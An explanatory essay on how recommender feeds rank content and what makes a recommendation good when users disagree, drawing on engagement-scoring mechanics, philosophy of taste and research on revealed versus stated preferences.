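# What makes a recommendation good when users disagree, and who should decide

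## How recommender systems choose what to show

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from many and orders them for a person. These systems produce feeds on Facebook, TikTok and X, rows of films on Netflix, playlists on Spotify and product suggestions on Amazon. Unlike a search engine, they can work without a query from the user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives news as an example of why this is useful, because people cannot search for an event they have not heard about.

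People who build recommender systems usually say that they pick "good" items for each user, but users disagree about what is good. A person may click on things they wouldn't approve of after some thought, and an item that pleases one person can harm another. A company that runs a feed has to rank something first every time someone opens the app, so it settles these disagreements in practice, whether or not anyone has debated them.

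### From a large stock to a short list

A large platform holds billions of posts, and a user will look at a few dozen. No computer could evaluate every post for every user in the fraction of a second before the feed loads, so engineers split the work into stages, which computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A fast, rough step called candidate generation narrows the posts to a few hundred. A slower, more precise model then estimates how the user would react to each of those, and the system ranks them by those estimates.

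The social network X (formerly Twitter) has published the code for its "For You" feed. According to the accompanying description (X, 2026), candidate posts come from two sources. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a search across the whole network, which represents the user and every post as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

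For each remaining post, X's model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, share or linger on it, follow its author, mark it "not interested", block or mute the author, report it, or react in several other ways. The system combines these probabilities into a single score, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear too often, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes spam and gore. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an online walk-through of the code, the August 2026 version gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and displays 35.

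Recommender systems predict how a user will respond to a post mainly from how similar users engaged with similar posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Two users count as similar if they have reacted to many of the same things, and two posts count as similar if many of the same people have reacted to them. Age, language and location help when a user is new, but they matter less as the record of the user's behaviour grows.

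Matrix factorisation, a classic technique, predicts users' reactions from records of their past reactions. The records form a grid with a row for each user, a column for each video and a reaction in some of the cells. Most cells are empty because each user has seen only a small fraction of the videos. The algorithm looks for a small set of hidden attributes that would reproduce the filled cells. If there are two, and they happen to correspond to "funny" and "informative", each video has two numbers for how much it has of each attribute, and each user has two for how much they care about each. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a predicted reaction for any empty cell. A user who cares about both (1, 1) gets a prediction of 2 for a video that is both (1, 1), and of 1 for a video that is only funny (1, 0). The algorithm produces these numbers without labelling the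 attributes. Larger systems now mostly use embeddings, often learned by neural networks, but they still match users to items through learned numbers.

These forecasts are not very accurate for individual users. Narayanan reported in 2023 that users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. He attributed this to people being hard to predict. The same systems are much better at predicting which posts will appeal to a large crowd or a particular niche.

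### The score, and who sets the weights

Engagement is what a user observably does with an item, such as clicking, watching, liking, replying or sharing. Platforms rely on it because nearly every item on the screen produces a reaction, or an informative lack of one, within seconds. A company may care about advertising revenue, whether users come back next year, or its effect on public life, but none of these gives a usable signal about which post to show one person at a particular moment.

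Because there are many kinds of reaction, the system needs a rule for combining them. The usual one is a weighted sum:

**score(user, item) = Σ weight(reaction) × P(reaction | user, item)**

The system estimates the probability that a user would react in each possible way if shown an item. It multiplies each probability by a fixed number for that reaction, called a weight, and adds up the results to get the item's score. Weights can be negative, and X gives negative ones to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post the user would probably report ranks lower.

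Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking a provocative question and a 3% chance of replying to that. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and the question scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so the photo goes first. If the weight of a reply is raised to 10, the photo scores 0.20 and the question scores 0.34, so the question goes first.

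The accuracy of these probabilities is a factual question. If a model gives each of a thousand showings of a post a 10% chance of a like, users should like it in about a hundred of them, and if they like it in three hundred, the estimate was too low. Accuracy is hard to measure because a platform records reactions only to what it chose to show. People also pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so engineers have to separate the appeal of a post from the appeal of its position. Better data or experiments can reduce both problems.

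Observation can show how often people reply, how long their replies are, and whether people who get replies return to the app, but it can't show that a reply is worth ten likes. Choosing that weight requires a purpose. A company that wants conversation has reason to give replies more weight than a company that wants quiet browsing. Tech Policy Press' *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* treats the choice between active engagement and passive consumption as one of the main ones designers must make.

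Platforms also choose which reactions to predict. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to ranking them by how long it expected users to watch. The click predictions may have been accurate, but YouTube had decided that clicks were the wrong thing to count. Stray and colleagues make the general point that the values a recommender embodies depend partly on which reactions it predicts and how it combines them.

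A company can learn the weights from data instead of choosing them by hand. It can, for instance, find the weights that best predict whether a user will still be active in six months. Which weights do that is a factual question, but someone must first choose six-month activity as the goal, and that choice has no more support from the data than the old weights had. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on its model to estimate relevance, but the process still ends with a weighted sum.

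The size of a weight is partly a technical matter. People report posts far less often than they like them, so a report needs a large weight for its tiny probability to affect the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the ratio of two weights therefore shouldn't be read as an exchange rate between reactions that have actually happened. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, so outsiders can now examine them.

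A company that gives up prediction and shows the newest posts first is still choosing how to rank them, by recency alone. This rule favours people who post often, and Narayanan notes that accounts that already have a large following keep their advantage under it.

### "Find good items"

Researchers have long called the recommender's job "find good items", and the way they measured success at it goes back to the first systems of the 1990s. One of these, GroupLens, asked readers of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to rate articles from 1 to 5. It then predicted a reader's rating of an unread article from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In *Human-centered recommender systems* (2021), Konstan and Terveen observe that researchers on GroupLens and two similar projects assumed the most accurate predictions were the best ones and would lead to good recommendations.

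Researchers measure a recommender system's accuracy by hiding some of the ratings in a dataset, having the algorithm predict them, and comparing its predictions with the actual ratings. A common measure is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. If the algorithm predicts 4, 3 and 5 where the users gave 5, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, the average of their squares is about 1.67, and the root mean squared error is about 1.29. Other measures apply to ranked lists and give a higher score when the items a user is known to like are near the top. Netflix greatly encouraged this approach in 2006, when it released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate algorithm.

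In *Recommendations with a Purpose* (2016), Jannach and Adomavicius asked whether the field had come to treat its measures as its goal. They reviewed the 63 long papers from the previous two years of RecSys, the field's main conference, and found that about 85% used at least one measure of accuracy. About 20% tried to improve something else, such as the diversity or novelty of the list, and about another 20% looked at business measures such as click-through rates. They credited the standard approach with giving researchers a common vocabulary and reproducible results, but objected that people in the field rarely asked outright what a good recommendation is and used an error score as the default answer.

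Jannach and Adomavicius base their main argument on the fact that one task can serve different purposes. On a film site, "find good items" may mean a satisfying evening for the viewer and more hours of viewing for the company. More viewing does not necessarily mean more satisfaction, and a better accuracy score guarantees neither. They also describe a shop that steers customers towards high-margin products that still match their tastes reasonably well. Customers who assume these are the most relevant products may keep making slightly poor purchases for years. To help researchers notice such cases, they proposed stating four things separately: the overall goal of the user or the company, the purpose of the recommendations, the task the software performs, and the number that measures how well it performs that task.

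John Riedl, one of the field's pioneers, illustrated the same problem with a joke. He said he could build a supermarket recommender with a superb purchase rate by printing a sign that read "buy bananas and bread". American shoppers buy both constantly, so the sign would nearly always be right, but it would be almost useless because they would have bought both anyway. Konstan and Terveen, who retell the story, add that obvious suggestions can help a new user trust that the system has understood them. Even then, the value lies in the trust, which the purchase rate does not measure.

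The count of papers describes what academics measured in the mid-2010s. By then, companies had been looking beyond accuracy for some time. Konstan and Terveen recall that early business customers might begin with accuracy but eventually wanted to know about clicks, purchases and added sales. Adopting these measures didn't settle whose purposes they should serve. In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi argue that "finding good items" is too broad to be very useful until someone specifies the space of options, what counts as a good recommendation, and how to evaluate the system. They also argue that an answer framed around the user alone leaves out other people the recommendations affect.

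### Ana, Ben and three items

Suppose a platform can put one of three items at the top of the feed: an angry political clip from an unknown account, a news report from an established outlet, or a video about a hobby. Two users, Ana and Ben, are about to open the app, and both have that hobby. The numbers below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Item | Ana: engagement | Ana: endorsement | Ben: engagement | Ben: endorsement | Source rating | Effect on others |
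|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political clip | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| News report | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hobby video | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Engagement here is the predicted probability that the user will watch or read the item to the end. Endorsement is the predicted probability that the user would, on reflection, approve of having been shown it. The source rating is how reliable the publisher or account is in general, regardless of the merit of this item. The last column rates the effects on people other than the viewer, and higher is better. We assume every prediction is correct, so disagreements about the case can't come from forecasting errors.

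A platform that ranks by engagement alone gives each user's first column a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The clip then ranks first for both users. Ana's list is the clip (0.8), the hobby video (0.5) and the news report (0.4), and Ben's is the clip (0.7), the hobby video (0.5) and the news report (0.2). By the field's usual measure this result is perfect, because the system predicted exactly what each user would do and put the most likely item first.

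Ana would rather not have seen the clip, while Ben would be glad to see it. Such a result is plausible. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, compared with a chronological feed. The clip also comes from a poorly rated source, and it does the least good, or the most harm, to people who never chose to watch it.

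Is it good for Ana, Ben or anyone else that the clip comes first? And who should decide: Ana and Ben, the company, professionals such as journalists, the public, or the state? Answering one question does not answer the other. Ana may have every right to choose her own feed and still choose badly, and a company may pick the right item for her without having the right to make that choice.

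## What a good recommendation can mean when tastes differ

People who call a recommendation good may be praising any of four things: the item, how well it suits the person, the recommender's judgment given what they knew, or the outcome. Suppose a friend sends Ana, who is allergic to peanuts, to a Thai restaurant. The cooking may be excellent, but the restaurant suits her badly. The advice was still sensible if the friend had no way of knowing about the allergy. If the kitchen has run out of peanuts that evening and Ana eats well, the outcome is good.

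Two people can therefore disagree about a recommendation because one is judging the restaurant and the other is judging Ana's evening. The same happens with feeds. The news report that a platform could show Ben may be good journalism, but there is only a 0.3 chance that he would approve of seeing it. An editor may call it a good recommendation because the report is good, while a product manager may call it a bad one because it probably doesn't suit Ben.

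Good advice can turn out badly because predictions are uncertain. The hobby video has a 0.6 chance of Ana's approval. If a platform recommends it to 1,000 people with the same predicted chance, about 600 will be glad and 400 won't. The advice was equally good in every case, because the platform had no information that distinguished the two groups. One bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of bad advice. The quality of advice also depends on what the platform could have found out. A restaurant app that never asks about allergies gives worse advice than one that does, even if both make full use of the information they have.

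The British philosopher Peter Geach's account of the word "good", in *Good and Evil* (1956), helps explain these misunderstandings. He contrasted "red car" with "good car". If one person sees a distant red shape, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, they can work out together that it is a red car. They can't combine observations this way to work out that it is a good car, because there is no goodness to detect apart from what cars should be like. Geach concluded that "good" always takes its standard from a noun, even when the speaker leaves the noun out.

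The word "good" isn't vague or ambiguous just because different kinds of things need different qualities to be good. Geach compared it to "the square of". The number you multiply by to get a square changes from one number to the next, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, the nouns "knife" and "stomach" each determine which qualities make one good. He added that a person who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for (it measures humidity) doesn't yet know what a good hygrometer is. When people disagree about what a recommendation is for, as a viewer and a film site may, they have the same difficulty saying what a good one is.

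Geach also held that once the noun has a clear meaning, the standard does not depend on anyone's tastes. Someone bored by cricket can still describe a good batting wicket. This works less well for things whose purpose is to please, such as songs and desserts, because whether they serve that purpose depends on people's tastes.

Geach thought "good event" was an empty phrase, since "event" supplies no standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. But Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. As Lee (2023) puts the view, events are at most good or bad for certain individuals understood in certain ways. Critics reply that people do use "good" and "bad" without a noun. For example, a person can call a nuclear missile a superb missile and also think it bad that it exists. Even if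 the critics are right, someone who says it is good that the political clip came first in a feed has left out whom it is good for, and in what respect.

### Advice that works and advice that people follow

A doctor may know of two diets. The strict one works for nearly everyone who keeps to it, but few people do. The milder one works less well, but most patients can manage it. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) called the first kind of advice "goal-directed" and the second "adoption-directed", and asked people which an app should give.

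The participants were 1,589 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read about one of four situations: driving to an airport to catch a flight, investing for retirement, training for a five-kilometre race, or living more healthily after a medical check-up. They then chose between two app screens, answering as the app's developer, as its user, or as someone judging which advice was more ethical. Some participants learned that the goal-directed advice gave a 90% chance of success but only 15% of users would follow it, while the adoption-directed advice gave a 15% chance and 90% would follow it. For the others, the goal-directed advice gave a 60% chance and 45% would follow it, while the adoption-directed advice gave a 45% chance and 60% would follow it. Users who followed neither had a 1% chance of success.

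Dove and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or did not understand that the success rate and the share of followers were independent of each other. Of the 817 who remained, 80.5% chose the goal-directed advice. The figure was 89.6% for the flight, about 81% for investing, and about 74% for both the race and healthy living. The role people played made little difference. Among the 444 who failed the question about independence, only about two thirds chose the goal-directed advice, so including them would have left a smaller majority.

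Dove and colleagues linked this result to earlier findings that people avoid choices that are worse for the individual even when they do more good in total. Their figures can't support that link, because both kinds of advice lead to the same number of successes among the users who follow them. Out of 1,000 users, 150 follow the goal-directed advice and 90% of them succeed, while 900 follow the adoption-directed advice and 15% succeed, which makes 135 successes in each case. The other pair of figures gives 270 either way. Counting the 1% chance for users who don't follow the advice puts the goal-directed advice slightly ahead, by about 144 to 136 in the first pair. The adoption-directed advice does more good only if partial success has value. A traveller can't partly catch a flight, which may be one reason support for the goal-directed advice was highest in that case. To learn whether people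 would give up some total benefit for the sake of the committed few, researchers would have to offer them unequal totals.

Unlike the participants, an app can also give different users different advice, and Dove and colleagues suggest something along these lines. If 15% of all users would follow a strict plan, their individual chances can still differ widely, because some almost certainly will follow it and others almost certainly won't. An app that can tell them apart can give each group the advice that suits it. The risk is that the app misjudges someone who would have kept to the strict plan and never offers it. A feed that ranks purely by engagement has a cruder bias towards adoption, because its score rises with the chance that a person will click and doesn't include what the person gains by clicking.

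### The relativist argument

Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from the variety of tastes, namely that nobody can say which recommendations are good. The argument runs as follows:

1. A recommendation is good only by the standards of the person who receives it.
2. Those standards differ from person to person.
3. None of these differing standards is mistaken.
4. Therefore, there is no shared fact about which recommendations are good.

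The view that a recommendation is good for someone only because of how they respond to it is most convincing for a song. If Ana loves a song and Ben can't bear it, it is hard to see what error Ben has made, or what besides Ana's response could make the song a good recommendation for her. But a listener can judge a song too early. Ana might have dismissed the same song after ten seconds through a broken speaker, then changed her mind when she heard it properly.

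The restaurant example shows that the first premise is ambiguous. If Ana's "standards" are just what she enjoys eating, the premise is false, because a delicious peanut sauce could kill her. If her standards include staying alive, the premise is more plausible, but she has no special authority to judge whether the restaurant meets them. That depends on what is in the sauce, which the cook may know better than she does.

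Borrowers can reasonably want different things from a loan. One will pay a lot to have the money today, while another would rather wait and save. But suppose one lender charges 5% a month and another charges 30% a year, on otherwise identical terms. A borrower who picks the first because 5 is smaller than 30 will owe about £1,796 after a year on a loan of £1,000, if he repays nothing before then. With the other loan, he would owe £1,300. He was right to want to pay as little as possible, but he was mistaken about which loan would cost less. The second premise supports relativism less than it seems to here, because nearly all borrowers want to pay less for the same loan, and where their standards agree, the same loan is better for all of them.

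A video claiming that vaccines cause autism is the hardest case for the argument. A viewer may enjoy it because it confirms what he already thinks, and by that standard it is a good recommendation. As medical information it is bad, because the claim is false no matter who watches. If he wanted to know whether to vaccinate his child, the recommendation is also bad by his own standard. If he wanted only agreement, a defender of the first premise must say that the recommendation was good and that nothing else counts, not even the risk that his child will give other children measles.

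The argument is therefore strongest when the item is meant for enjoyment and the person has given it a fair try. Even then, philosophers disagree about how much follows from the argument.

### Hume's judges

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), began with a version of the relativist's case. A thousand people may have a thousand different feelings about the same object, and all of the feelings are "right", because a feeling does not describe anything outside itself. Hume thought it is also common sense that some judgments of taste are better than others. Claiming that John Ogilby, a minor poet, was the equal of Milton would seem as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

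Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste could be better than another's. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thought that beauty is a feeling, but that certain qualities in objects are suited to producing it, and that some people detect those qualities better than others. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have sound sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparable works, and freedom from prejudice.

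Hume accepted that some disputes would remain, because people differ in temperament, age and culture without anyone being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show that one of these preferences is right. Hume's account therefore leaves room both for merit, which good judges can assess, and for fit, which depends on the person. A music service that followed it would treat some songs as better than others but still recommend different songs to different listeners.

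The usual objection is that the account is circular, because we need to know which works are good to recognise the good judges. Hume answered that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact that people can investigate like any other. He also pointed to works such as Homer's, which have pleased readers in very different times and places. These answers reduce the circularity, but Ben can still ask why the judges' verdict should matter to him if he doesn't enjoy what they enjoy. Hume's best reply is his remark that many people who would miss a beauty on their own can relish it once someone points it out. This gives Ben a reason to try what the judges recommend, although he may not like it.

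### Disagreement without fault

*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2003) examines the cases that Hume regarded as blameless. It defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to rule this out. Suppose Ana believes that a song is beautiful and Ben believes that it isn't. If the song is beautiful, Ben's belief is untrue, and if it isn't, Ana's is. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

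Ana and Ben would not contradict each other if they were only reporting their own preferences, but Kölbel argued that believing one thing is better than another is different from believing that you prefer it. In his example, he believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he thinks that the first belief was false but that he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He could not think this if the two beliefs had the same content.

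Kölbel instead redefined a mistake as believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. The rules of thought require everyone's perspectives to agree on some subjects, such as how many chairs are in a room, but not on others, such as whether sardines are tasty, because believing that sardines are tasty should go with wanting to eat them, and people's bodies and palates differ. Even on these subjects, people can make mistakes, for instance by forgetting what they are judging. On his account, Ana and Ben can therefore disagree about the song without either being mistaken, but anyone who believes the false claim about vaccines is mistaken.

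The main difficulty is whether any disagreement remains. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) compared claims about taste with claims about time. If one person says at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and another says at 3 p.m. that he isn't, they don't disagree, because each claim is about a different moment. If Ana's belief has to match only Ana's taste, and Ben's only Ben's, they seem not to disagree either.

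MacFarlane's solution makes the truth of a taste claim depend on the taste of whoever assesses it, who may not be the person who made it. When Ana assesses the dispute, her taste settles both claims, so hers is accurate and Ben's is not. When Ben assesses it, the result is reversed. Nobody can count both claims as accurate, which MacFarlane thinks is why they feel opposed. His solution also explains why people take back old judgements. As a boy he used to say that fish sticks were delicious, and as an adult he disagrees with his younger self, which would make no sense if the boy had only been reporting what he liked. He suggested that people argue about taste to bring their tastes closer together, since sharing a sense of humour or a liking for the same food is useful.

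Carter argued in *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* (2014) that disagreement normally gives people some reason, at least sometimes, to reconsider what they believe, whereas a relativist's faultless disagreement never does. If so, what the relativist describes may not be disagreement at all. MacFarlane's point about shared tastes gives Ana a motive to try to like what Ben likes, but not evidence that she was wrong. Others doubt that ordinary talk about taste needs such an elaborate theory. Barker argued in *Negotiating Taste* that such disputes depend partly on how the earlier conversation has fixed the use of a vague word, and that this can explain faultless disagreement without making truth relative to a judge.

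Carter's objection is serious, but a recommender system doesn't need to answer it, because the system can estimate what to show Ana without deciding whether the song is beautiful. Neither theory is enough to defend the relativist argument about recommendations in general. Kölbel kept objective subjects separate, and MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) left open whether all evaluative words behave like "tasty".

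### Why "good for Ana" can be true

MacFarlane also pointed out that the relativity disappears when a speaker says whose taste is in question. Whether licorice is tasty may depend on who is assessing the claim, but whether it is tasty to Bill is the same for every assessor. Similarly, someone wondering which brand of dog food is tastiest will try to work out what the dog would like, and their own taste is irrelevant.

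"Good for Ana" can work in the same way. "Good" is incomplete on its own, as "to the left" is until someone says to the left of what. Once the speaker supplies the missing part, the claim can be true or false. If "good for Ana" means that she would approve, on reflection, of seeing an item, the political clip is probably not good for her, and Ben can accept this while saying truly that it is good for him. The phrase might instead mean that the clip makes her life go better, and theories of welfare differ about what that involves. The speaker has to choose a meaning, but Ana's opinion does not then automatically settle whether the claim is true. She may sincerely say that a restaurant is good for her and be wrong because of an ingredient she doesn't know about.

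The relativist's conclusion therefore fails even for songs. Ana, Ben and the company can all know that a song suits Ana and not Ben, and this is a shared fact about which recommendation is good for whom. Differences in taste support the weaker conclusion that one ranking need not be the best for everyone.

### The engineer who asked for a measure

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post by Vendrov and Nixon on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that large platforms optimise for numbers that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, and that these are only weakly related to what users care about. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender system replied that it was unclear what "aligned" with users' interests meant. People would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, the engineer said, so in that basic sense the system was already aligned.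 The engineer complained that even if the post's claim was true, it was of little use without a measure, because nobody could tell whether a change had brought the system any closer to users' interests.

The engineer had practical reasons for scepticism. Few Netflix users rate what they watch, and people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. The engineer did not know how to interpret it if Netflix gave people what they said they wanted and more of them cancelled. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours of viewing, so if people pay for what they want, the company already has a reason to provide it.

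The engineer was right that a team can't reliably improve a system without evidence of whether its changes help, but the goal can still be meaningful without that evidence. A peanut allergy was dangerous before anyone had a test for it, and the danger was the reason to develop one. Beating random choice is a very low standard, since a restaurant guide could do that and still send Ana somewhere that makes her ill. One person in the discussion doubted that recommenders meet even that standard, having tried to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the person wanted. That person suggested asking whether users are better off with the recommender than without it, which is a higher standard and harder to measure.

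Partial measures exist. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, in *What are you optimizing for?*, described companies that had changed real recommender systems to serve values such as well-being and factual accuracy, often by training software on examples that people had labelled. They also named better measures as one of the main things still needed, which supports part of the engineer's complaint. Subscription renewals are another measure, but a rough one. Customers also pay for the catalogue, the price and a series the whole family follows, and may keep paying for years while ignoring most of what the system recommends. A renewal is therefore weak evidence that last night's film was a good suggestion, and a free feed funded by advertising has no renewals to count.

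## What a user's reaction shows about what the user wants

A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, and a stated preference is what the person reports when asked. If Ana watches the political clip to the end but then says she doesn't want to see clips like it, her revealed preference conflicts with her stated one. Feeds rank mainly by revealed preferences, so their quality depends on how well reactions show what people want.

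### The case for trusting reactions

Reactions are plentiful, while very few users answer a survey about any given post. Reactions also take time and effort. A user has to spend twenty minutes to watch a twenty-minute video, but can say in a second that they like documentaries. This makes reactions hard to fake in bulk. One person can easily like a friend's dull post, but imitating the viewing of a million people takes many accounts and a lot of work.

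Ranking by reactions also leaves the judgement to the user. A company that overrides what people do has to rely on someone's opinion of what they ought to want. The crime shows that the Netflix customers watched may reflect their tastes better than the documentaries they asked for. Milli and colleagues note that economists usually trust choices over answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and can depend on how a researcher asks the question.

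Experiments give this case some support. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement, so the algorithmic feed was better if behaviour is the test. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 6,488 people were recommended either a random news article or one that software had picked using their reactions to 42 earlier posts. The personalised picks did better on every measure, including whether people felt better off for reading the article, so reactions clearly carry information about what people value.

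How much a reaction shows about what a user wants depends on the reaction and on where it took place. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The interests users had selected matched their clicks better than chance but covered only some of the topics they clicked on most. The app's recommendation list for the day included the clicked article only about 11% of the time, and many clicks came through other routes, such as headlines, search and notifications. These records show which articles people opened but not whether they read them, and a missing click may only mean that the person never saw the headline.

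If the chance of watching to the end shows how much a user wants a clip, Ana wants this one slightly more than Ben does (0.8 against 0.7), although she, unlike Ben, would probably regret watching it. Someone who judges what users want by their reactions has to say either that Ana's regret is insincere or that she can watch something without wanting it.

### How engagement can rise while users get less

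Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take the second view. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl, so a host who refills it out of kindness could make the guest's evening worse.

Their mathematical model assumes that the platform wants only to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour, so the problems it produces don't come from greed. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Items arrive one at a time, and four numbers determine what happens:

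- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- **W** is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- **q**, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p**, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next item without deciding to.

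A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

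**expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

**expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

The reflective self can predict all this, and it keeps the user away from the platform if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses more moreish content and nothing else changes.

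| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees sessions grow from five items to nine and concludes that users are happier, but their utility has fallen from 5 to 1. Sessions peak at ten items when p is 5/6, and utility is then zero. If p rises any further, the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

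Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform keeps p at 0 and improves its content so that q rises to 0.875, the average session is eight items long and utility is 8. In the table, sessions of the same length give a utility of only 2. A platform can't tell these cases apart by session length.

Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because the items that hook people may also be the ones they enjoy. If an item's value to the user, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + p, the user's utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p increases to roughly 0.55. Utility then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9, where sessions are longest, at about 14.5 items.

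Engagement can be misleading even when users have no impulsive self. A user may need five short lessons to fix a tap, each with a value of 3, which gives a utility of 10. If the platform stretches the material into ten lessons with a value of 1.5 each, the session doubles in length and utility falls to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value. They also prove that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value.

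A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking a small sample of users how long they had meant to stay. If they wanted five items and saw eight, the three extra items imply that p is 0.75. The platform could also check whether people visit less often as their sessions get longer, or suggest a break and see how many leave. Cutting regretted time to zero would be a poor goal, though, because people who never visit also have no regretted time.

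The model proves that engagement and utility can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self is right about what the user wants and can predict how a visit will go. Given those assumptions, the clip keeps Ana watching after her reflective self has lost interest, while Ben's reflective self still benefits from it. Showing more clips like it could lengthen both users' sessions but would benefit only Ben.

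### Whether people want what the algorithm picks

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues compared an engagement-based feed with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

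Time spent on a site seems to be a poor guide to what people say they want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, a very small difference compared with how much the ratings varied. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, and made readers angrier.

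These results suggest that many people are in Ana's position with political posts. But the audit compared two sets of tweets and did not record how each user reacted to each tweet, so it can't show that any one person engaged with a tweet they didn't want to see. An average can also hide many people like Ben, who would have said they wanted the angry tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets, about twenty in all, by stated preference. A "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and the top ten formed a new feed. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and was less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other political side. The new feed had fewer attacks on the user's own side and about as many on the other side as before.

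The same thing happens with the invented numbers for Ana and Ben. Ranked by endorsement, Ana's feed starts with the news report (0.7), followed by the hobby video (0.6) and the clip (0.2). Ben's still starts with the clip (0.8) and ends with the news report (0.3). Asking people what they want helps Ana avoid a clip she would regret, but Ben still gets the angry political clip first because he approves of it.

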